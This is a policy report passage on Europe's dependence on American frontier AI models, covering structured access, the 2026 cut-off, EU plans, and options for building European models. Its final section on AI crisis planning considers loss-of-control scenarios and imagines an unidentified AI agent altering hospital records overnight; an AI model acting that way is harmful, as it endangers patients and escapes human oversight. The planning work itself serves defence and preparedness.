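A developer can also restrict a model without being ordered to. One way is structured access, which means giving a model to approved users on set conditions instead of releasing it to everyone. OpenAI used a version of this in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in stages because of concerns about disinformation. Since then the main concern has shifted to cyberattacks. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to users it had vetted. In September 2026 OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

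These restrictions have a reasonable purpose, because a tool that finds flaws in a bank's software helps both the bank and its attackers. But each developer chooses its own criteria for access. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published grounds, and what an organisation can do if it is denied access. Hannah Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (2026) that the first organisations to get Mythos Preview were the US government and a handful of mostly American firms. Australian firms joined later. A power company outside the first group has to wait while similar companies elsewhere repair their systems.

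Company and government decisions about who gets access to a model are becoming harder to tell apart. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, after sharing their names with officials. The June executive order also lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release and choose "trusted partners" with the government's help. The scheme is voluntary, but a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic has a strong reason to take part. A European agency that doesn't get access to a model may not know whether to complain to the developer or the US government.

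Public accounts conflict on which European bodies have access. The Next Web lists the EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) and NATO among the Glasswing members that lost access on 12 June, but also reports that ENISA was still negotiating access a few days earlier. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the US government the return of Mythos 5 to international partners. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, without naming any European body. The British institute clearly had access to Fable for testing. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had not run its own tests on Mythos by late October.

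To resolve this uncertainty, each government can ask public agencies and the operators of power grids, banks and hospitals which restricted models they can use. It should also record who approved the access, when it expires and whether it covers daily defensive work or only testing. The expiry date and permitted use matter because a tester who had a model for three weeks before its release can't use it later to repair a hospital's network.

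### The EU's action plan

On 7 July, less than a week after Fable returned, the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan* lists nine main actions, three of which directly concern access to models and the ability to test them.

| Action | Responsible | Due | What it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for structured access | Commission and ENISA | End of 2026 | Criteria for giving European organisations access to advanced models for cybersecurity |
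| Secure testing platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 | Simulated systems on which hospitals, banks or grid operators can try AI tools safely |
| Evaluation capacity | Commission, through a dedicated call | 2027 | European testing of models before release |

The blueprint is to cover EU institutions, national authorities, cybersecurity companies, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026). It should also include measures for when a supplier restricts or withdraws access, which would be the closest thing the EU has to a plan for another 12 June. But the blueprint is guidance and will impose no new duties on developers, and companies that follow it will still have to obey American law.

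Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations and notes that it relies on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos. As practical help, the Commission intends to explore buying access jointly with member states, and to let organisations run advanced models for cyber defence on the EU's AI factories. InfoCom puts the funding at €200m until the current EU budget ends.

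The Commission's summary, the *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, still described the first two results, the blueprint and the testing platform, as future work when it was last updated on 24 November. The summary may lag behind the work, so this doesn't prove that either is behind schedule, but only five weeks remained before the deadline. A government that wants contingency measures this winter should draft its own.

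Evaluation capacity matters because most organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, so European officials largely depend on other people's results. Under the AI Act, the EU AI Office can have independent experts evaluate a model. Its powers are set out in published law, whereas the American executive order relies on a classified threshold. However, the power to evaluate a model does not include a right to use it, so the AI Office could confirm that a model finds flaws in hospital software and still be unable to obtain it for any hospital.

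### Two strategies for dependent countries

Two papers from August 2026 accept that most countries will depend on foreign frontier models and discuss how to make that dependence safer. Merchant's report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney proposes "managed dependence" for Australia. The country would seek the same capabilities the US has at home, and reliable computing power in Australia for sensitive work. It would negotiate with the US government for political commitments, with developers for access to their models, and with American cloud companies for capacity inside Australia.

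In the other paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey consider how Britain could lose access through a developer's commercial failure as well as a government order, since some developers depend on huge amounts of outside investment. They want Britain to run frontier models locally, record the possible loss of access on its national risk register and in procurement terms, and seek guarantees from governments rather than rely on contracts with companies. They also recommend investing in talent and basic cybersecurity.

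The proposals differ mainly in how much trust in the United States they reflect. Merchant wants Australia to become so useful to American AI that cutting it off would harm the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski give more priority to equipment that keeps running after a cut-off. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers were similarly divided after the June order. Some demanded massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

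| Route | If the developer changes its terms | If Washington orders a cut-off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract | Can provide notice, refunds and help with switching | The developer obeys Washington | Cannot override US law |
| Agreement between governments | Helps if it covers ordinary customers too | Makes the order politically costly | The US can suspend or ignore it |
| Closed model in a US-run data centre in Europe | Depends on the contract | The operator may have to stop | Foreign control of the service |
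| Closed model on European-run machines | Existing copy keeps working | Existing copy keeps working | Needs consent, and becomes outdated |
| Market access as leverage | Gives the developer a reason to negotiate | Has little direct effect | A ban would hurt European users |
| Open-weight model | Downloaded copy keeps working | Downloaded copy keeps working | Usually behind the frontier |

### Contracts and agreements between governments

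Most contracts for AI services do not cover a sudden withdrawal by government order. An 18-day suspension is longer than the brief technical faults that usually earn customers a small credit, but shorter than the long failures that allow them to cancel. Spencer Fane recommends separate terms for such withdrawals, including prompt notice, reduced fees, help with moving to another model and, eventually, a right to cancel. Contracts could also require the supplier to show in advance that a substitute works.

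Such terms cost little, and every public body can ask for them now. For example, a tax office could require its supplier to keep an older model ready, since Anthropic's older models remained available in June. But no contract could have obliged Anthropic to keep Fable running against the order. According to RUSI, after the US tariff announcements of 2025, Microsoft promised its European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend services. This promise is useful, but a lawsuit helps immediately only if a judge blocks the order while the case continues.

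Merchant wants Australia to guard against such orders through its planned technology agreement with the US government, which issues them. The agreement would explicitly cover access to frontier AI and exempt Australia from export controls on models. She cites as a precedent AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Under AUKUS, Washington certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and allowed defence trade without licences.

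The EU would find this harder to copy. Merchant's case rests on decades of shared intelligence and joint military facilities, and no EU member belongs to Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The EU would also have to persuade Washington that 27 governments can keep a restricted model away from hostile states. Member states could start with a smaller group of approved users, such as national cyber agencies and grid operators, which would be easier to vet than every company in Europe.

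Britain's experience suggests two further conditions. Its technology agreement with the United States depended on progress in unrelated trade talks, which allowed the United States to suspend it as a punishment. Merchant therefore wants Australia's agreement to be separate from trade talks. Britain also has memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI about using AI in government, but they contain no terms for the wider market. A European agreement should also cover ordinary businesses, because otherwise a ministry might keep access to a model while its suppliers lose theirs.

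### Models hosted in Europe

"Hosted in Europe" can mean that an American company runs its model in a data centre on European soil. This can keep personal data in Europe and shorten response times, but the company still controls the service and remains subject to US law. Merchant gives the example of Australia's new Top Secret cloud, an A$2bn system that Amazon's cloud division will operate and for which Australia has no ready alternative. Local law gives the host government some power to resist a foreign order, but nobody knows in advance which government would prevail.

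In the second arrangement, the developer copies the model's weights onto machines that a European public body controls. Nobody abroad can then switch the model off, provided the software doesn't need regular approval from the developer's servers. This comes closest to the local deployment that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. Developers will be reluctant to agree, since anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model.

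The United States would also have firmer legal grounds to block such a transfer than it had for the June order. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a user who only receives answers has probably not received any technology, but that handing over the weights probably counts as releasing it. Europe would therefore need permission beforehand, but a copy it already had would keep running if relations later deteriorated.

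A local copy of a model keeps its abilities but falls behind newer models. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated, the newest models will handle tasks eight times as long after one year. This gap hardly matters for summarising medical records, but it matters a great deal for defending a network against attackers who use the newest model. An agreement on local copies should therefore include regular updates.

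### Market access as a bargaining counter

European customers are valuable to American developers, and the EU sets the conditions for selling AI in its market. It could in theory bar a model unless the developer guaranteed continued supply. But a ban would immediately cause the loss of access that the guarantee was meant to prevent. It would also put pressure on the developer, whereas the order on 12 June came from the US government. Anthropic complied with that order even though it had hundreds of millions of users to lose.

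Merchant's tests for a good bargaining asset help explain the weakness. The asset should be essential to the AI supply chain, hard to replace and available from few other sources. A country less closely aligned with the United States must also be able to credibly threaten to withhold it. European sales bring in revenue, but a model works just as well without them. When computing power is scarce, a developer can sell that capacity to other customers.

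Smaller conditions are more credible because a government can refuse to buy one model without denying it to every company in the country. Joint procurement would make such a refusal more expensive for the developer. Europe can also offer things that American companies need, such as sites for data centres. Merchant notes that data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection, and proposes that Australia approve new sites only if companies make commitments on capacity, continuity and price. European governments could do the same in the planned acceleration zones for data centres.

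This leverage works best against decisions that companies make freely, such as releasing a model in Europe months late or charging European customers more. It can also give a company a reason to lobby against an American order. Neither effect is strong enough to protect a service that must never stop.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A downloaded open-weight model would still work after a cut-off, but it would probably be weaker than the model it replaced. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier overall, and UK AISI estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. RUSI warns that the evidence for the widely cited lag is contested. It adds that some open models now come close to the leading models on cyber tests, although closed models keep an advantage in the most complex attacks.

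A lag of a few months can make a large difference in what a model can do. With the four-month doubling time, a model four months behind completes tasks half as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind completes tasks less than a third as long. These conversions are rough because the lag varies between types of work. They also apply only at the moment of the cut-off, and the gap would keep growing if new open-weight models stopped appearing.

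The lag matters more when somebody is competing with the user. Last spring's model may translate well enough for a court, but a bank defending itself against criminals needs a system that can keep up with theirs. Merchant makes this argument for access to frontier models, and British figures show how quickly attacks are improving. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of the steps, at about £65 per attempt.

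Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure currently protects more than a pound spent on training an advanced model. The attacks documented so far relied on unpatched software, default passwords and services that companies had left exposed to the internet. AI finds these weaknesses faster, but a well-maintained network has fewer of them. If they are right, basic security also makes it less dangerous to fall back on an open-weight model that lags behind the most advanced ones.

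The supply of open-weight models is also uncertain, because developers may stop giving away their best systems or governments may restrict their release. The United States has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open models at home. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that if it asked allies to follow, the same government would control both the main supplier and the fallback. A European government could refuse such a request more easily than it could force an American company to restore a service. It should download suitable models now, check them for security problems and store them on machines it controls.

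### When no guarantee holds

The main objection to negotiated access is that no guarantee binds a state in a crisis. A president who believes that a model could help an enemy attack the United States will cut off access despite a memorandum with Canberra or Brussels. Merchant largely accepts this, writing that an agreement is "only as durable as the interest sustaining it". She argues that a public agreement, local data centres and dependence on Australian minerals would all give the United States more to lose from a cut-off.

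This should deter a cut-off over a minor dispute, but it gives much less protection in a security emergency, when governments accept heavy losses. The objection is therefore decisive for services that cannot safely stop, and much weaker for the rest. An agreement that halves the chance of a cut-off is worth having for a ministry's drafting software, but a control room needs a working substitute even with an agreement.

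How long a service can manage without its model is a better guide to the backup it needs than the importance of the ministry that runs it. An office that could wait 18 days would have got through the June suspension without preparation. A hospital that can manage for only two days needs an open-weight model already installed and staff who have practised using it, because two days is too short to run a tender. A service that can't stop for even an hour needs a substitute model running all the time.

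Officials can check these estimates by switching off the foreign model for a day and measuring how much work the substitute completes. The exercise reduces output that day, but it is likely to reveal practical problems, such as instructions written for one model that work poorly with another. Officials can also enter the measured loss in a national risk register.

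## Deciding whether to build frontier models in Europe

Open-weight models can keep a service running after a cut-off, but new ones appear only as long as foreign developers keep releasing them. A government that wants more security can pay for its own frontier models, which would be among the most expensive parts of any preparedness plan. The public projects under way in December 2026 may produce good research, but none has the chips or the money to catch up with the leading American developers.

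### Four choices

The cheapest option is to build no frontier model and spend the money on supplier guarantees, backup systems and adoption. This option suits a government that agrees with von der Leyen's remark in September that Europe need not develop frontier technology itself. It leaves Europe exposed if the guarantees fail and the supply of open-weight models ends.

A government can also back a European company. Mistral already has engineers, customers and working models, so large public orders could help it within months. But a company can later be sold. *Sovereign Compute* (aicentral, 2026) reports that the Canadian developer Cohere bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026, which raised doubts about whether Aleph Alpha would keep its commitments to European sovereignty. A government that pays for a company's growth should therefore ask for a veto over its sale.

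Building a frontier model jointly with other middle powers spreads the cost. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, so ten countries could share one and pay a tenth each. They would have to agree on where to put the computers, who leads the project and who may use the model.

Joining a US-led project would bring European researchers closest to the largest clusters and the strongest developers. It would also give Europe the least control, because the government that ordered the June 2026 cut-off would be in charge.

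### How far behind Europe is

The best European model is Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 38 points on an index that combines several tests. This makes it the strongest model from outside the United States and China, but open models from four Chinese developers score higher. Large 4 is 20 points behind the leader, Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5, which Artificial Analysis gave 58 points in September. It is about eight points behind the best open model, which its developer, Xiaomi, put at 46.3, according to SiliconANGLE.

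A gap in index points does not convert directly into months. Measuring the lag would require knowing when a leading model first scored 38 on the same version of the index, and Artificial Analysis changed the index in September. However, Large 4 is weaker than the best open-weight models, which Epoch AI puts about four months behind the frontier, so it is probably more than four months behind.

This is consistent with the 6-to-12-month lag that Negele and colleagues estimated in 2025 for an earlier Mistral model, also from Artificial Analysis data. Mistral's models also cost more in 2025 than those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at $2 to $5 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) compared with $0.50 to $2. A customer who cared only about quality and price had little reason to choose Mistral.

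### Capital and elite researchers

Besides computing power, a frontier developer needs investors who can wait for returns and researchers who know how to run very large experiments, and Europe is short of both.

Pension funds could supply long-term investment, but Negele and colleagues note that EU pension assets were only about 32 per cent of GDP in 2022, compared with 142 per cent in the United States. In February 2026 Mistral borrowed $830m against 13,800 NVIDIA chips in a new data centre near Paris, according to aicentral. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that Mistral and ASML also agreed at a Paris summit in December to develop European computing capacity together.

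The Commission's planned Sovereign Tech Equity Fund may help, though it would also invest in semiconductors and satellite links. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, argues that the EU meets its targets when it buys an asset or guarantees a market, and misses them when it relies on private investors, as the €50bn fund would. If that is right, a long-term public contract for Mistral's models would be more dependable support than another investment target.

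Most elite AI researchers work outside Europe. Negele and colleagues cite a 2022 count in which American organisations employed a majority of the world's top AI researchers, Chinese institutions about 12 per cent, and continental Europe and the UK about 8 per cent each. The EU has fewer than 63 qualified candidates for every 100 vacancies for advanced AI engineers. In a 2025 *Nature* poll, 75 per cent of the American scientists who responded said they were considering a move abroad. But people who want to leave are more likely to answer such a poll, and few of the respondents build frontier models.

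Salaries alone will not bring such people to Europe. A researcher who can run experiments on 50,000 chips in California would have to give up much of that work to join a lab with 5,000. Funding for staff and computing power therefore has to come at the same time.

### The Frontier AI Initiative

The European Commission announced the Frontier AI Initiative in its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 and launched it at a Berlin summit the following month, according to the Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* (2026). Negele and colleagues instead described two distinct projects with that name, one in Apply AI and one that France and Germany announced at the summit. They finished their study before anyone had published details of either project. The Commission's account is more reliable, because the Commission runs the initiative and wrote its account later.

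The plans for a "Frontier AI initiative" included two different projects. One was a competition in which developers of open models could win time on European supercomputers. The other was a non-profit research lab that France, Germany and the European Commission would found together. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, the founders wanted the lab to be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world and planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026. The lab would hand its most promising work to companies once private investors were ready to fund it.

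The closest thing to this lab so far is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which leaders presented in Paris on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists seven founding states working with the Commission: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. EFAI is probably the Franco-German plan under a new name, since it has the same legal character and main sponsors. But Libnanews' detailed account of the launch, *Intelligence artificielle*, does not mention the earlier plan, so this remains an inference.

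Libnanews puts the resources for EFAI's first phase at over €1bn. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, have promised €800m over five years. Part of this is computing time and engineering help rather than cash, and the founders have not published the split. The seven states are also considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years. They plan to pool this time in a public consortium, which would own the lab. The lab would hire researchers and choose projects, and should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

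Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a lab for frontier models, but the lab's plans point to longer-term research. Eska's *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that the lab will look beyond today's large language models, for example to models that predict how the physical world behaves and AI tools for scientific discovery.

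The chip time on offer would leave EFAI far from frontier training. A hundred million hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. If they were H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year, enough for one frontier training run at the upper end of today's range and very little else. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the lab's allowance for all five years would cover less than a third of one frontier run in late 2028. The best reason to fund EFAI is that it could still make an important discovery with less computing power.

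### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The competition, called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, has moved faster than the lab. The Commission opened it in February 2026, asking for proposals for a model with more than 400 billion parameters. In June it chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large applied research organisation, is a partner (Petryszyn, 2026, *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*).

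The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for one year, with no cash, according to the blog post *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. If, for illustration, the whole network had 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, the prize would let EUROPA perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. That would be enough to train a serious model, but only about a third of what a training run at the upper end of today's range needs.

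The threshold of 400 billion parameters is also a poor guide to quality. Domyn has already built a model with 355 billion, and Mistral Large 4 has more than twice the threshold but still performs worse than the leading models. EUROPA's most useful contribution may be in languages such as Maltese or Latvian, which commercial developers have little reason to prioritise. When the Commission announced the winner, the consortium had not published a release date or a licence.

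aicentral criticises the choice of a single winner because Europe's strategy then has no fallback if EUROPA fails. This overstates the danger, since Mistral continues to build models without the prize. But the Commission could reduce the risk at no extra cost by making part of the computing time conditional on interim results and offering it to the runner-up if EUROPA misses them.

### The multinational blueprint

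*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for a joint project. The memo has 29 authors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Two of them, Negele and Lucia Velasco, also co-wrote the RAND Europe study, so the two publications are not independent. Abecassis and colleagues use the term "AI bridge powers" for countries that have considerable AI talent and infrastructure, but too little to sustain frontier development alone. They claim that a partnership of these countries can produce frontier models, and that the countries need such a partnership to protect their sovereignty.

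Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries give the United States or China power over their economies if they adopt those states' AI systems, and fall behind if they don't. They think imported models, open models and national champions all involve unacceptable compromises. They argue that pooling resources would give the partners enough computing power for training, let them share the cost of expert-labelled data and give researchers working abroad a reason to return.

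They project the cost of a leading training run and of the cluster behind it:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
| One computing cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

The projections assume that past growth will continue, at 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for clusters. They start from systems that the American company xAI built. They leave out salaries, and a leading developer may carry out several runs a year. The memo's plan for computing power relies on existing supercomputers, such as Germany's Jupiter with 24,000 chips, and on five gigafactories by 2027. It also assumes the United States will keep selling chips to the partners.

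Abecassis and colleagues want a few core sites, fewer than there are member states, so that researchers work close together. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and could receive licences in proportion to their contributions, much as countries share the costs of the physics laboratory CERN. Governments would supervise an appointed leadership that could make daily decisions without unanimous agreement. The memo leaves the founding members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. These are the hardest questions, and members would disagree over them much more sharply if they waited until they had a valuable model.

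### Could the partnership reach the frontier?

The claim holds for the frontier of 2025. According to the memo, the G7 countries other than the United States have computing power equal to 79,000 H100s, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. If these countries devoted all of it to one project at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 37 days. A training run two years later that was 25 times as large would take two and a half years on the same chips. Both runs would take longer in practice, because no government would stop all its other computing work and training across several countries is slower than training at one site.

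Delays have since weakened the plan. The memo forecast that the gigafactories would open by 2027, but they are unlikely to do so before the end of 2028. If the length of tasks that AI can handle keeps doubling every four months, the leaders' models will by then handle tasks several hundred times as long as they could in November 2025.

The cost estimates may also be too low. The memo projects $1.1bn for a leading run in 2026, but cites an earlier prediction by Anthropic's chief executive of $5bn to $10bn for the same year. The Centre for Future Generations says the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. If the memo's 2025 figure grew at that rate, a run in 2028 would cost about $21bn instead of $6.6bn.

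Cost alone does not rule out building frontier models in Europe. A $20.6bn cluster would take roughly 0.1 per cent of the EU's yearly output, and several partners could share the expense. But they would also need another, larger cluster soon afterwards, a steady supply of American chips, and several hundred people with rare experience.

The memo is too optimistic about those people. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The count includes anyone who grew up elsewhere, even if they have lived in California for 20 years. It is also based on academic citations, which are weak evidence that someone can run a training project on 100,000 chips.

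Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partners need not match American spending, because new methods could let them reach the frontier more cheaply. DeepSeek came close to the leaders with less money. This could happen again, but nobody can plan when a breakthrough will come, and the leaders can copy one once the partnership publishes it. The memo therefore makes a reasonable case for a joint bet on research, but does not show that Europe could reach the frontier and stay there.

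### A partnership led by the United States

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, started from the same rising costs but proposed instead that the United States, its allies and private companies carry out frontier training together at a few highly secure sites, beginning with a pilot project. He expected that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips, 5 GW of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, which almost no company could afford.

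Access to advanced chips is the incentive to join the partnership. Under a related agreement that Belfield modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries with internationally certified rules for frontier AI could import the best chips. A European government would accept inspections and common safety rules, and in return its companies could keep buying from NVIDIA. Belfield relies on American control over chips to keep countries in the partnership, unlike Abecassis and colleagues, who want partners to escape American control over models.

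His proposal solves the problems of scale that the blueprint leaves unsolved. It could also replace several competing projects with one, which would leave fewer sites to protect from spies. But its incentive is close to coercion for a country that has no other source of chips, and Europe would depend on the American government even more than it does now.

The events of 2026 make the proposal less attractive. Even Britain, one of America's closest allies, got no exemption from the June order. Europe also cannot start such a project by itself. If the US government ever offers one, European governments should ask for copies of the finished models, kept on machines they control, and a vote on who may use the models. Otherwise, Europe would pay for a model that another government could withdraw.

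### Will AI research by AI widen the gap?

Negele and colleagues expect the use of AI in AI research to compound the leaders' advantage, even over rivals only a few months behind. For example, if the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, a leader nine months ahead of a European project has models that can handle tasks nearly five times as long. If using AI in AI research cuts the doubling time to two months, the same nine-month lead means the leader's models can handle tasks about 23 times as long.

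Abecassis and colleagues use this prospect as a reason to build now, before the gap becomes too large to close. Their argument only works for a project that reaches the frontier before the acceleration begins, which a lab that opens in mid-2027 with about 11,400 chips will not do. European researchers can also use the leaders' models to speed up their own work, which narrows the gap a little, but they would lose that help in a cut-off, when they would need it most. This objection is therefore strong against a late attempt to copy the leaders, but weaker against research on problems they neglect, such as making models reliable enough for a factory or a court.

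### Is the money better spent on use?

The Belgian company ePotentia has seen EU-funded groups spend 18 months training a model that three free models had overtaken by the time it was finished. ePotentia's *The gaps in Europe’s Frontier AI Strategy* (2026) argues that adapting existing models to steelmaking, batteries or medicine is harder and more useful than reviewers assume. ePotentia develops such adapted systems, so it would benefit if reviewers valued this work more. It still wants Europe to keep the ability to train frontier models, in case licences or export rules change.

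Developers may stop releasing free models. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to withhold open models once these become dangerous enough, and note that Meta's Llama licence already bars most military uses. Their evidence on open models is mixed, since they put the lag at more than six months in one place and at three months for certain abilities in another.

ePotentia is right that, for most public services and companies, a euro spent on adaptation will do more than a euro spent on training. Defence and intelligence are the main exceptions. A government can meet their needs at moderate cost by paying a few European teams, through public contracts and prizes such as the Grand Challenge, to keep training models somewhat behind the frontier. If the supply of open models stopped, these teams could continue from the last good release instead of having to learn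 to train large models from scratch.

### Does another developer add risk?

Another frontier developer would give spies another target and could add to the pressure on other developers to hurry. Security is a serious problem even for rich companies. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff. Reaching that level would be even harder for a new lab spread over several countries.

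The Centre for Future Generations expects a non-profit to face less commercial and geopolitical pressure to release models early, which would let it put research ahead of near-term capabilities. It would also have more time for safety tests, provided that the governments backing it don't push for early releases for prestige. The risk of misuse also depends on how capable the model is. An open EUROPA model weaker than existing Chinese ones would give criminals little they don't already have, but an open model at the frontier could help them a great deal, and nobody could recall it. Sponsors should therefore agree on a minimum security level and on who can block a release before they pay for a large cluster.

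### How a failing project would show it

A European project's lag behind the leading developers is a better measure of its success than its test scores. Even a struggling project can publish rising scores, because almost every new model is better than the last. Every six months, an outside body could run the newest European model on tests that the developer has not seen and work out when a leading model first achieved the same result. If the lag grows from nine months to twelve, the project is failing, even if its scores have risen.

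EFAI's first test comes at the end of June 2027. By then it should have a director, two working legal entities, and chip time that each state has reserved by contract. If the states are still "studying" their contribution, researchers will have no chip time to use. The founders should also publish how much of the €800m is cash and how much is in-kind help such as engineering support, because the lab needs cash to pay salaries.

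EUROPA should release a publicly downloadable model within a few months of using up its year of computing time. If the model is weaker in French and Polish than free models from the year before, and few public bodies use it in smaller languages, the Commission should not repeat the prize in the same form. For both projects, losing several senior researchers to American companies in the first two years would be an early warning, because researchers usually know before the sponsors whether the work is competitive.

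Joint projects are hard to stop because each government has jobs or a site to protect. The sponsors can make stopping easier by paying in stages and writing down beforehand which result would end the funding. A reasonable rule would be to approve no frontier-scale cluster until the team has trained a model that matches the best open-weight model of the same size, and to move the money to adapting existing models if the team fails twice.

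## Preparing for AI emergencies and economic disruption

Chips, contracts and models help in an emergency only if officials know who may use them and when. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then plan for those at the top. This suits river floods, which have long records, but there are almost no records of AI crises. In capability-based planning, officials start with what a state must be able to do, such as isolating a network or testing a suspect model, and check whether it could do so in many different crises.

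### Planning for many crises at once

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI. It cites British pandemic planning as a warning against preparing for one expected crisis. Influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not account for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

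American homeland security planners used the method in the 2000s, when they used 15 scenarios to work out what the country needed. Twelve of these concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of needs. Mengesha and colleagues chose their scenarios systematically to make such a bias easier to see. They took four types of crisis: loss of human control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each type they asked three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, they asked whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three questions give eight combinations of answers, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. When more than one fitted, they chose the more severe, so the resulting library leans towards disasters. The paper gives both 28 and 29 as the number of scenarios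 in the library.

The paper defines a capability as an action and a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make up the ability to cut off a model that is already in use. The list has 65 capabilities. For each capability in each scenario, raters ask:

1. Does the crisis create a need for it?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How much would it help, on a scale of one to three?
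5. How much harm would using it do, on the same scale?

A gap is a capability that a crisis requires but a government couldn't improvise. Officials can rank these capabilities by whatever rule they prefer. Under a "no-regret" rule, they count the scenarios in which a capability is needed, helps at least moderately and does no severe harm. Under a stricter rule, they count only those in which it changes the course of the crisis.

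The five researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They judged that a government would have to prepare 12 of these in advance. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), where existing agencies can do part of the work.

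Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. Under the strict rule, however, mobilising institutions counted in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model ranked first at 32 per cent. Coordination therefore helps in most crises but seldom ends one, so a plan also needs some power to shut AI systems down.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters considered 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them may be no better prepared than one with none. They reach this conclusion partly because they asked a yes-or-no question about whether the response would fail. In practice, a government that contained a model slowly would probably do better than one that couldn't contain it at all.

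The ratings are informed guesses about things no state has done, and another team would have chosen other scenarios. The method also assumes a generally competent government, so it doesn't measure what capacity Portugal or Latvia actually has. But the advice that is easiest to follow hardly depends on the ratings, and it is that a government should name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check which contacts it already has with developers, suppliers and foreign regulators.

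### One emergency from detection to recovery

Suppose that at 3 a.m. an AI agent starts changing appointment and laboratory records in a network of public hospitals with 40,000 staff. Nobody knows who is running it. A night technician sees thousands of edits from a single account, more than any human clerk could make. She needs one number to call at the national cyber agency, and permission to call it before she is certain what is happening.

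The agency's duty officer then has to tell the hospitals' management, the health ministry and the AI Office, and ask the large developers whether the agent is theirs. Someone must also decide whether to disconnect systems that doctors are using. Waiting for a cabinet meeting would leave the agent running all morning, so a plan could let the head of the cyber agency order a disconnection for 24 hours, after which the health minister would have to confirm it.

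The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to make a named executive accountable for AI risks and to accept beforehand that internet-facing services may be briefly unavailable. This is easier for a tax website than for a hospital, so the hospitals need a list that doctors have approved:

| System | Action in the first hour | Substitute |
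|---|---|---|
| Public booking website | Switch off | Telephone |
| Old laboratory computers | Isolate from the network | Staff telephone urgent results |
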